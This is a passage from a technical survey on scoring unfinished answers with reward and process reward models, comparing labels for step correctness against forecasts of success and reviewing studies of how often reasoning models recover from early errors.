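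Xie and colleagues measured how often inherited labels disagree with judgments of the partial answers themselves. They gave pairs of shortened answers from HH-RLHF to two large language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human judges, and asked which partial answer was better. The models agreed with the inherited labels in fewer than 45% of pairs at five tokens and fewer than 65% at 50 tokens. Ties count as disagreement, and two answers often share their first few words, which may be why agreement at five tokens is below 50%. The models were also told to compare the partial answers as they stood, while an inherited label records how each answer ended.

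The same paper defines an ideal called *score consistency*. A reward model has this property if, whenever one finished answer scores at least as high as another, each beginning of the first answer also scores at least as high as the beginning of the same length from the second. Every beginning of the best answer would then have the top score for its length, so guided generation could reach the best answer simply by always taking the highest-scoring next token.

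Existing reward models are far from this ideal. On HH-RLHF, they scored the beginning of the preferred answer higher in 57% of pairs at five tokens and 60% at 50. But the ideal is of doubtful value, since it doesn't allow a good answer to start worse than a worse one. Suppose one opening can lead to the best answer or the worst, and another always leads to an average one. The first opening must score at least as high as the second because it can lead to the best answer, and no higher because it can lead to the worst, so the two must tie. The same is true of any two openings whose possible endings overlap in this way. The reward model that gives zero until the end satisfies the definition because all its prefixes tie, but that also makes it useless as a guide.

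Xie and colleagues follow the ideal only in part. They cut each pair of answers at a few random points and give each beginning the label of its full answer. A second reward model, trained on finished answers, then scores the two beginnings. If the losing answer's beginning scores higher, they discard the shortened pair. They keep the others and give more weight to those with a wide gap between the two scores.

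This filter made a large difference. The researchers tested the trained reward model with six ways of choosing text and two Llama models, and had GPT-4 compare the results with ordinary, unguided answers. The new reward model did better than the original in 11 of the 12 settings with the filter, but worse in 11 of the 12 without it. In one setting, GPT-4 rated 68% of answers at least as good as the unguided ones with the original reward model, 74% with the filtered version and 65% with the unfiltered one. The unfiltered version also led to broken text, such as a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

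The filter depends on a standard reward model's scores for prefixes, which the theorem leaves undetermined. Xie and colleagues defend this choice by showing that such scores agree with their GPT-4-type judges in more than 65% of pairs at every length they tested. The filter therefore favours openings that look good so far. Suppose openings with a slip win 30 of 100 comparisons, and the standard reward model always scores them lower because of the slip. The filter then discards all 30 wins and keeps all 70 losses. The reward model trained on the remaining pairs never learns to prefer a weak opening, but its training data also contain no examples of a weak opening that recovers.

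### Scoring only complete segments

*Cascade Reward Sampling* leaves the reward model alone and changes where the program consults it. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on whole answers might cope with a beginning that forms a complete thought. To find the boundaries, they use the writing model's own uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. H is low within a phrase, where the next token is often easy to predict, and rises where a new thought begins and many tokens are possible. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers set the boundary at H = 3, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When H reaches that level, the program ends the segment just before the uncertain token and scores everything written so far. It also ends any segment that gets too long,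 for example at 32 tokens.

On HH-RLHF, the reward model picked the preferred answer more accurately at these uncertainty-based boundaries than at cuts of fixed length, and its partial scores correlated more strongly with the final ones. Uncertainty may not be essential, however. When Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead, GPT-4 rated the answers written under the reward model's guidance slightly higher, at 7.80 out of 10 compared with 7.66. The uncertainty rule needed fewer calls to the writing model, 568 per answer instead of 880. The reward model seems to do better when the text could plausibly end at the cut.

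Li and colleagues go further and propose that, at such boundaries, the reward model's score approximates the value function V, the expected outcome. But when they generated answers at random and scored their beginnings, longer beginnings had higher scores on average. This counts against the proposal, because the average of V stays level as a model writes. Their program allows for the trend by requiring a higher score as the answer grows. The scores may still rank beginnings of similar length, but a program that compared a short beginning with a long one would tend to favour the long one.

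### Training every token to forecast the end

Nikulkov's *temporally coherent* training aims to make a reward model estimate the expected outcome directly. It keeps the usual loss on finished answers and adds two penalties on the scores of unfinished ones. The score after token *k* is rₖ, and the final score is r_K.

The *lookahead* penalty is the sum of (rₖ − r_K)², the squared difference between the score at token k and the final score, over all the earlier tokens. Similar prefixes appear in the data with different endings, and the mean of their final scores minimizes the average squared difference. The penalty therefore pulls each rₖ towards the expected final score.

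The *smoothness* penalty is the sum of (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)² over neighbouring tokens. It reduces jitter in the score, which should hardly move on most tokens because they are filler.

In both cases, training treats the later score as a fixed target and moves the earlier score towards it. Without this rule, the lookahead penalty could pull the final score towards poor early guesses. The smoothness penalty would also blur real changes in the chance of success, because each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. In the earlier version of the chairs example, the chance of success drops from 0.952 to 0.70 when the model writes 58, but the blurred score would be about 0.83 at that token.

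The method needs no new labels, and it hardly affects accuracy on finished answers:

| Base model | Finished answers, standard | Finished answers, coherent | First halves, standard | First halves, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
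| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

On first halves, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 33.6 percentage points, and those built on the two smallest Qwen3 models gained the least. The 32-billion-parameter reward model predicted the preferred answer from first halves with 88.9% accuracy, almost as well as from whole answers, so the first halves must have contained most of the evidence. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't explain why the standard reward model scored only 60.1% on the same text, although even a perfect judge can predict poorly when the beginning of an answer contains little evidence.

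The result may slightly overstate how well the method works. The midpoint of a long answer comes at a later token than the midpoint of a short one, so if longer answers tend to win, the midpoint's position alone is a clue. That clue isn't available while an answer is still being generated, because the midpoint can't be located until the answer's final length is known.

Nikulkov also tested a rival approach that derives a score from two language models, one trained on preferences and one not. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and keeps a running total, which can score an answer at any point. These totals were right for 73.6% to 79.8% of first halves, more often than coherent training on three of the four smaller Qwen3 models. On finished answers, they were less accurate than the other methods, at 78.2% to 84.4%.

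Nikulkov found that coherent scores still differ from the expected final score, with larger errors for shorter prefixes. Coherent training also uses the reward model's own final score as the target, so if the model overrates confident answers once they are finished, it will learn to overrate them before they are finished too.

One of his examples shows how a flawed beginning affects such a score. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and the answer runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The seventh number should be 8, not 10. The standard reward model's score fluctuates throughout, while the coherent score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. Both changes make sense if the score is a forecast of the finished answer's quality. After the 10, the answer might well have continued with 15 and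 25, so the correct 13 improved the forecast even though the 10 was still wrong.

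## Correct so far versus likely to end correct

Nikulkov's coherent score fell at the wrong Fibonacci number and partly recovered afterwards, as a forecast should. But someone checking the answer for errors needs to know that the seventh number is wrong, even though the numbers after it are correct. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, could provide either kind of information, depending on how it was trained. Researchers have trained such models to judge whether the steps are correct, and also to judge *reachability*, meaning whether the answer can still come out right.

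You can't tell from the name "process reward model" which target a model was trained on. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that other papers sometimes define these models as forecasters of the final answer, but it uses step correctness. *FunPRM* (2026), which scores computer code function by function, uses the forecast. The two targets agree only if the model producing the answer never recovers from a wrong step and always has some chance of success after a correct one.

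### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. Under their instructions, a step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution, so the definition covered both correctness and reachability. Every step before the mistake was labelled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it were labelled "incorrect".

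The best-known human labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is correct but makes none, and a negative one is wrong or unreasonable. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the training data contain almost no examples of a model correcting itself. The trained model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so five steps at 0.95 give 0.77.

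"Correct" has more than one meaning. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that the solution does not justify, while ProcessBench, a common test of error finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A true but unjustified step can therefore be an error in *LeanPRM* but not in ProcessBench.

A model may also learn to predict something other than what its labels record. Uesato and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict, at every step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human labels of whether each step was correct 85% of the time, but matched labels of whether the final answer was right only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.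 Wrong steps lead to right answers more often when models often correct themselves.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with labels produced by the sampling method used to estimate V, the expected outcome. A language model called the *completer* writes N continuations from the end of each step. The *soft label* for the step is K/N, the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their model on hard labels with N = 8.

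The hard label is very lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability V, the chance that a step gets the good label is

1 − (1 − V)⁸

If 70% of continuations from a step fail, all eight sampled continuations fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the step still gets the good label about 94% of the time.

Whether that is a mistake depends on why the continuations fail. Suppose a model answering the question about a round trip at 30 and 60 miles an hour has correctly found both travel times, but then averages the two speeds in 70% of continuations. The good label is right about the steps so far. Now suppose a weak model has written 17 × 4 = 58 in the chairs answer and corrects it in only 30% of continuations. This prefix is just as likely to get the good label, but here the label is wrong about the steps so far. The soft label would be about 0.3 in both cases, which is an accurate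 forecast but doesn't show which prefix contains the error.

Sampling more continuations makes the hard label even more lenient. An error that the completer corrects one time in twenty is labelled good 19% of the time with four continuations, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels with its researchers' own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems and found signs of this. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

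The choice of label also affects what the trained model's score means. The usual loss for a label q and a predicted score p is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its average is smallest when p equals the average label for prefixes of that kind. A model trained on soft labels therefore learns to output V, and one trained on hard labels learns to output 1 − (1 − V)⁸. With hard labels, a prefix with a 30% chance of success should score 0.94, one with a 50% chance 0.996, and one with a 90% chance almost exactly 1. These scores still rank the prefixes correctly, but the gaps among promising prefixes are so small that ordinary errors in the model's scores would hide them.

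*MM-PRM* (2025), which scores reasoning about mathematics problems with images, uses soft labels because a sound step in an ambiguous problem may have a low success rate, and a cut-off could then misrepresent the step's quality. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, prefer hard labels. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving thousands of correct steps labels below 1 blurs the distinction the model is supposed to learn. In their experiments, the two kinds of label performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after they removed many unreliable examples.

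Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one continuation to succeed, and results got worse as the requirement rose. The average speed example suggests why. If at least four of the eight continuations had to succeed, its correct beginning would be labeled good only 19% of the time. A strict rule can therefore label correct work on hard problems as bad, although requiring only one success labels many beginnings that contain errors as good.

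*GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps are wrong even though some of their continuations succeed. It therefore divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, a measure related to the prefix gain. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar rule to programs that write software tests, but for a first step it instead requires a success rate of at least 0.5. In the earlier version of the chairs example, writing 58 lowers V from 0.952 to 0.70, a ratio of 0.74, which a strict enough threshold would catch. But writing the false total, 398, leaves V at 0.70, a ratio of 1, so the rule passes the second wrong number.

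### Choosing answers and finding errors

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 examples once with sampled continuations and once with a large language model as judge, and they also used 264,000 examples from OpenAI's human-labelled data. They tested each trained model on picking one of eight solutions to each problem and on finding the first error in the ProcessBench solutions. The score for finding errors, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one.

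| Source of labels | Correct answers when picking one of eight | Error finding (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two jobs, as we would expect if sampled continuations teach a model to forecast answers and the other labels teach it to check steps. The differences in the middle column are small, though, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. The gap in error finding is more convincing because, although the human labels covered different problems, the first two rows share the same problems and solutions.

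The sampled labels worked best on easy problems. On grade-school problems, they gave the highest F1 of the three, 74.0. On olympiad problems, their F1 was 19.4, and the model trained on them reported an error in 59% of the solutions that had none, compared with 3% for the model trained on the AI judge's labels. Hard problems would produce this pattern because the completer often fails even after a correct step. If it succeeds one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the correct step is labeled as bad.

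The two targets disagree on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of them across the four problem sets, and one trained on the human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues improved on both by keeping only the examples where sampled continuations and the AI judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the original set. Using the same filter on a larger dataset, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that found 53.9% of these errors and reached an overall F1 of 73.5.

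### Solutions that correct themselves

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested what happens when a correct solution includes a mistake and its correction. They assembled two sets of solutions that all ended with the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made errors and fixed them. They then measured how often three existing process reward models judged the solutions correct:

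| Process reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The Math-Shepherd model did worst, even though it was trained to predict reachability and all of these answers came out right. Its completer was an older 7-billion-parameter model that wrote short solutions and probably rarely corrected itself, so the Math-Shepherd model would have learned from its training data that errors usually lead to wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also point out that self-correcting solutions are much longer than those in the usual training data, and this length could lower the scores regardless of errors.

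A high score in the right-hand column doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges well, because it could accept these solutions by missing their errors. When Yang and colleagues tested individual steps, the Qwen model labelled 97% of the correct steps as correct, but only 63% of the steps it labelled correct actually were. The Math-Shepherd model was too strict, labelling only 38% of the correct steps as correct.

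Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling steps after an error. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or begins a new, error-free approach. In the chairs answer, the total of 398 is wrong because it builds on an earlier mistake, even though 340 + 58 is 398. The line that changes 17 × 4 to 68 is correct because it fixes that mistake.

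They had a reasoning model apply these rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on 1.7 million examples. Its F1 on individual steps was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing model. When it picked one of 64 solutions to each problem in a standard set of 500, 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up. The quality of the labels depends heavily on which model does the labelling. People who checked samples found that OpenAI's o1 labelled 96% of steps acceptably and GPT-4o only 67%.

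It is less clear whether the labels after the first error caused the improvement. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues discarded those labels and added enough other solutions to make up for the lost labels. When picking from 64 solutions, the resulting model matched the full method at 79.2% on the set of 500 problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, the full method led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The extra labels clearly provide more training data per solution, but the evidence that the model learns something new from them is weak.

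The paper also measures how much sampled labels depend on the completer. Two models, one built on Qwen2.5 and one on Llama 3.1, each produced hard labels for the steps of 1,000 solutions. They agreed on 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Where they disagree, both labels could be right as forecasts, since V depends on the model, but one must be wrong if the labels are read as statements about whether the step is correct. Read that way, the 21% disagreement means the two sets have an average error rate of at least 10.5%, and higher if both models got any of the same steps wrong.

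### Discounting later corrections

Sampled labels can be adjusted to ignore successes that depend on a correction. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with *reflection-aware* relabelling. A language model reads every continuation that reaches the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. After 17 × 4 = 58, any continuation that reaches 408 must replace the 58, so with a perfect judge all eight continuations would count as failures and the step would get a bad label. This in effect tests whether the model can reach the answer without undoing the step, which is the second condition in the instructions Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators.

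Xie and colleagues compared the labels with OpenAI's human labels. With seven different completers, ordinary hard labels were right for 61% to 67% of steps, and relabelling raised this to between 67% and 71%. The method can't fix the label of a correct step whose continuations all fail, and it will miss cases where a model replaces a number without mentioning the mistake. Training a process reward model on the new labels raised its F1 for finding errors on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. Further rounds of training, in which the model's own score replaced any label that differed greatly from it, raised the F1 to 57.4.

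*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Once a prefix contains an error, it and every longer prefix count as wrong. This makes it possible to train a model without step labels. The model predicts an error probability pₜ for the prefix ending at each step t, and training pushes a weighted average of these probabilities to match whether the final answer was wrong. The weights are proportional to e^(pₜ/α), so prefixes with higher error probabilities count more. With α = 0.2, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 combine to 0.89, while their ordinary average is 0.63. On the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, this method reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained on the sampled hard labels.

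The weakest-link principle conflicts with the training signal when a model corrects itself. The chairs answer contains an error but reaches the right result, so the method would treat the whole chain as sound. Jia and colleagues simulated this problem by replacing a fifth of the correct solutions in a human-labelled dataset with flawed ones still marked correct, and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

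In an appendix, Jia and colleagues outline how to extend the principle to reasoning that backtracks. The solution becomes a graph in which each conclusion is linked to the statements it depends on. When the model retracts a conclusion, the program deletes it, and the process reward model scores only what remains. Deleting 58 from the chairs answer would also remove 398, which depends on it, and leave 340 and 68. The error probability should then fall, which would show that the correction helped. They present this as a concept and have not tested it. It requires a program that can detect what the model has retracted, and it suits only repairable flaws, because a dangerous instruction deleted from the graph would still be on the user's screen.

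### The chairs answer under each rule

The table below applies these rules to the chairs answer, using the earlier success rates. It assumes that a model that has corrected the product is as reliable as if it had written 68 at first.

| Step | All steps so far correct? | Propagation and cessation | Hard label, 8 continuations | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | Yes | Correct | Good | 0.95 |
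| 17 × 4 = 58 | No | Wrong | Good | 0.70 |
| The total is 398 | No | Wrong | Good | 0.70 |
| 17 × 4 is really 68 | No | Correct | Good | 0.98 |
| The total is 408 | No | Correct | Good | 1.00 |

The hard label never reflects the slip. At a success rate of 0.70, the chance that all eight continuations fail is less than 1 in 10,000. Reflection-aware relabelling and deleting retracted conclusions would both give the same verdicts as propagation and cessation.

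### Which target for which purpose

Step correctness is the natural target for finding errors. A student who reads a solution needs every line to be right, and a check of the final answer can miss a wrong line. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model asked how many face masks someone uses every two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number. For short solutions, the location of the first error may be enough. Long reasoning with several false starts also needs labels on later steps to show where an error propagates and where it ceases.

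In principle, reachability is the better guide for a search. If the chairs prefix ending in 58 has a 70% chance of success and a flawless start to another attempt has a 50% chance, a program searching for the right answer should keep the flawed one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a judge trained on success rates did guide a search better than one trained on step correctness. Yang and colleagues' results favour step correctness. When a program chose among eight candidates for each next step, it solved 75.0% of the 500 problems with their step-correctness model, and 70.2% and 70.6% with two models trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels. Those two had learned from shorter solutions and an older completer, so the comparison is better evidence about the quality of the labels than about the target.

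Another advantage of step correctness in a search is that it doesn't depend on the model that continues the text. Yang and colleagues trained two judges on the same solutions, one with their own labels and one with hard labels from a Qwen-based completer. When the judges picked one of 64 solutions by a Llama-based model, the first was right on 51.8% of problems and the second on 43.6%. A developer who always uses the same writing model can sample continuations from it, but one who often changes models may do better with step correctness.

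Forecasting requires the success rate, measured with the model that will finish the answer. A hard label can't distinguish a 50% chance from a 98% chance, and a step checker doesn't estimate a chance. The soft label suits forecasting but is noisy, and Li and colleagues built BetaPRM to handle that noise.

The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently across steps. Multiplying makes sense for step correctness, because a solution is free of errors only if every step is. Multiplying the forecasts in the table gives 0.46 for an answer that has already reached the right total. Averaging them, as *FunPRM* does with its scores, gives 0.87. The last forecast, 1.00, already reflects the slip and its correction. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues used their models to choose among finished solutions, the last score worked best for models trained on sampled continuations, while the product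 or the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or an AI judge.

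## How often reasoning recovers from a bad start

A step checker and a forecast differ most on solutions that go wrong and then recover, so it matters how common those solutions are. Published figures vary widely, mostly because researchers define a bad start differently and include different questions. In one experiment, changing a single result in the opening of a model's reasoning cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%. In another, nine models nearly always reached the right answer after researchers had disrupted their reasoning.

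### The first step and the final answer

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the start of a model's reasoning strongly affects the result. They studied two small reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often try several approaches. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 60 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. These models tend to begin a new approach with the word "Alternatively", so the researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They then ended the reasoning there, had the model answer immediately, and counted the first step as correct if that answer was right.

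The correctness of the first step correlated with the correctness of the final answer (0.60). On average, final accuracy was 40 points lower after an incorrect first step than after a correct one. The gap was 43 points on the hardest group of questions and 33 points on the easiest.

A first step counts as "incorrect" here if it contains a mistake or if the model hasn't yet worked out enough to answer. The Canberra answer would probably count as incorrect if cut off after "Sydney is the biggest city", although nothing up to that point is false. The correlation therefore shows that models that have the right answer early usually keep it, and that models without it early often never find it. It is weak evidence of how often models recover from mistakes.

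In a second experiment in the same paper, Liao and colleagues did insert a mistake. They took the written conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the opening of a new chain of thought. In another version, they also changed the result by 1 or 10, so that 100 + 13 came to 103, for example. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time after the correct opening and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

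Both versions had the same question and almost the same text, so the altered result must have caused the fall. But the opening is a nearly finished solution that ends in a wrong number, and the model may just copy that number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this tendency in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model was right only 35% of the time when sound reasoning ended in a line stating a wrong answer, and otherwise it gave the stated answer. It was right 99% of the time when corrupted reasoning ended in a line stating the right answer. The steep falls that Liao and colleagues measured may therefore reflect small models' tendency to copy a stated result more than the damage an early slip does to later reasoning.

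### Starts that two models failed to repair

LaBoR, a benchmark from Liao and colleagues, uses starts that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote itself. The model wrote up to eight first steps for each competition question, which gave 667 candidates. The researchers discarded those from which it could answer correctly. They then had that model and a 14-billion-parameter one continue from the rest, and discarded every start from which either model reached the right answer. Of the 301 that remained, they kept one per question, for a total of 53.

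Eight open models then attempted these questions both from scratch and from the flawed starts. Most scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the flawed start, a loss of about two to six of the 53 questions. Only Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, was unaffected, and it had the best accuracy, at 47.2%.

These losses are far smaller than the 66 and 34 points in the altered-number experiment, partly because the baseline is different. That experiment compared a wrong opening with one that had nearly solved the problem, while the prefix gain is measured against no opening at all. The LaBoR starts also stop well before a final result, so they contain no wrong answer to copy.

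The losses are hard to generalize because of how Liao and colleagues chose the starts. Keeping only starts that two models failed to repair should make recovery look rarer than it is. But the same filter also tends to select questions that are too hard for the models, where a bad start can't do much harm because the attempt would fail anyway. Some of the starts are also barely wrong. One of the paper's two printed examples contains a description of a grid of squares, a correct count of its sides and a suggestion that the problem might be treated as a graph. The annotators list the graph idea as a mistake because it makes the problem needlessly abstract.

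### Reflection mostly confirms

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models do after reaching an answer but before committing to it. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers call the text between two successive answers a *reflection*. A reflection is *confirmatory* if it leaves the answer unchanged or replaces one right answer with an equivalent one, and *corrective* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

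More than 90% of reflections confirmed the first answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, and it understates how often a model corrects a wrong answer, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and gives an answer five times in each, which makes four reflections per solution and 400 in total. If 30 of the first answers are wrong and the model corrects three of them, fewer than 1% of the reflections are corrective. Accuracy still rises by three points, and the model has recovered from one in ten of its wrong first answers.

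The method also does not count corrections made before the first answer. In the chairs answer, the model first gets a total of 398 and then changes it to 408, which counts as one corrective reflection. If it had changed 58 to 68 before adding up, its first answer would have been 408, and the analysis would have recorded no correction.

Kang and colleagues also found that training on reflection mostly improves a model's first answers. They trained two models on solutions cut off after the first answer, and then on solutions cut off after the sixth, with the same number of training tokens. Accuracy was about 4.1 points higher with the longer solutions, with 3.8 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

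### Why the answer changes in 32% of cases, or 2%

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed at least once, in any direction, in 32% of queries. This measures something different from the 2% figure. They forced the model to answer before it had reasoned at all and again after every sentence of reasoning, and they ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences.

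That average combines very different tasks. The answer changed in about 76% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool. It changed in 73% of problems from AIME 2026. The title's claim that models decide early therefore fits choosing a tool much better than mathematics. Removing all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning lowered its accuracy on the numerical problems by 60 points, so most of the changes there must have been improvements.

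Replacing an answer the model was forced to give before any reasoning hardly counts as recovery, because that answer is little more than a guess. *VERS* (2026) used a later starting point. On 387 questions, it asked for the model's current answer at each paragraph break until four in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. Returning this settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue as usual. Since 60.5% of the settled answers were wrong, the model must have corrected at least about 23% of the wrong ones, and more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

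Forced answers understate the model's ability even here. When the model stopped reasoning at the same point but wrote a normal answer, its accuracy was 49.4%. It therefore recovered about ten of the 13.7 points without further private reasoning, probably because it could still do some work while writing its answer.

| Study | Starting point | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Answer forced before any reasoning | Queries where the answer later changes | 32% overall, 76% on numerical problems |
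| *VERS* | Forced answer that has stayed the same four times | Accuracy gained by continuing | 13.7 points |
| Kang and colleagues | First answer the model reaches unprompted | Accuracy gained by continuing | 1.4 to 3.5 points |
| Kang and colleagues | Every answer except the last | Reflections that turn a wrong answer into a right one | Mostly under 2% |

The gains shrink as the starting point moves later. A model that reaches an answer unprompted has often already checked its steps, so it can find fewer of the remaining errors.

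### Recovery from inserted errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found more recovery than these results might suggest. They took the first 100 tokens of a solution and had another language model introduce an error, such as moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The model under test then finished the solution without any hint that something was wrong. In the *on-policy* test, the opening was the model's own apart from the error. In the *off-policy* test, a different model had written it. These are four of the seven models' results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

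| Model | No error inserted | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 90% of its normal accuracy when continuing from altered versions of its own openings, while Command R7B kept about 12%. Some of the models without special training in long reasoning also corrected themselves. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then changed it to the 1.2 given in the question.

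QwQ's large drop with another model's opening shows that recovery can depend on style. Silver and colleagues read its solutions and found that it often didn't start checking its work as usual when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. Neither test measures recovery from natural mistakes, because even in the on-policy test, another model chose the error. Wu and colleagues found that a model can catch planted errors much more reliably than its own.

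The strongest evidence of recovery comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted the reasoning of nine open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. The seven kinds of interruption included a false step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then wrote eight continuations. In most conditions, at least five of the eight were correct on nearly every problem. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

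Recovery made the reasoning longer, more than tripling its length after some interruptions. It often began with a phrase expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning removed many of these phrases, and accuracy fell. A judge that marks down every hesitant phrase might discard attempts just as they start to recover.

In this experiment, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and interrupted only correct reasoning. In most conditions, everything before the interruption was sound, so the model could ignore one bad passage and carry on. LaBoR, by contrast, consists of starts from which two models had already failed. One would therefore expect the near-perfect recovery in the first case and some losses in the second even if the models were equally good at correcting errors in both.

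*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) also found that model size matters, in tests of 13 models whose parameter counts span three orders of magnitude. Inserted arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and the large models' by much less. Unit-conversion errors were harder to overcome, and still reduced medium-sized models' accuracy by over 5%.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) studied errors that models make themselves by tracing which earlier statements each step relied on. It found that 79.6% of these errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right. At most about one error in seven led directly to a wrong answer. Some of the other attempts may still have failed, since a model can abandon one wrong approach and then fail with another.

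### Training models to recover

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct individual steps. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step over a wrong one. In the second, it is given a solution that already contains a wrong step, and learns to prefer a continuation that acknowledges and fixes the error over one that builds on it.

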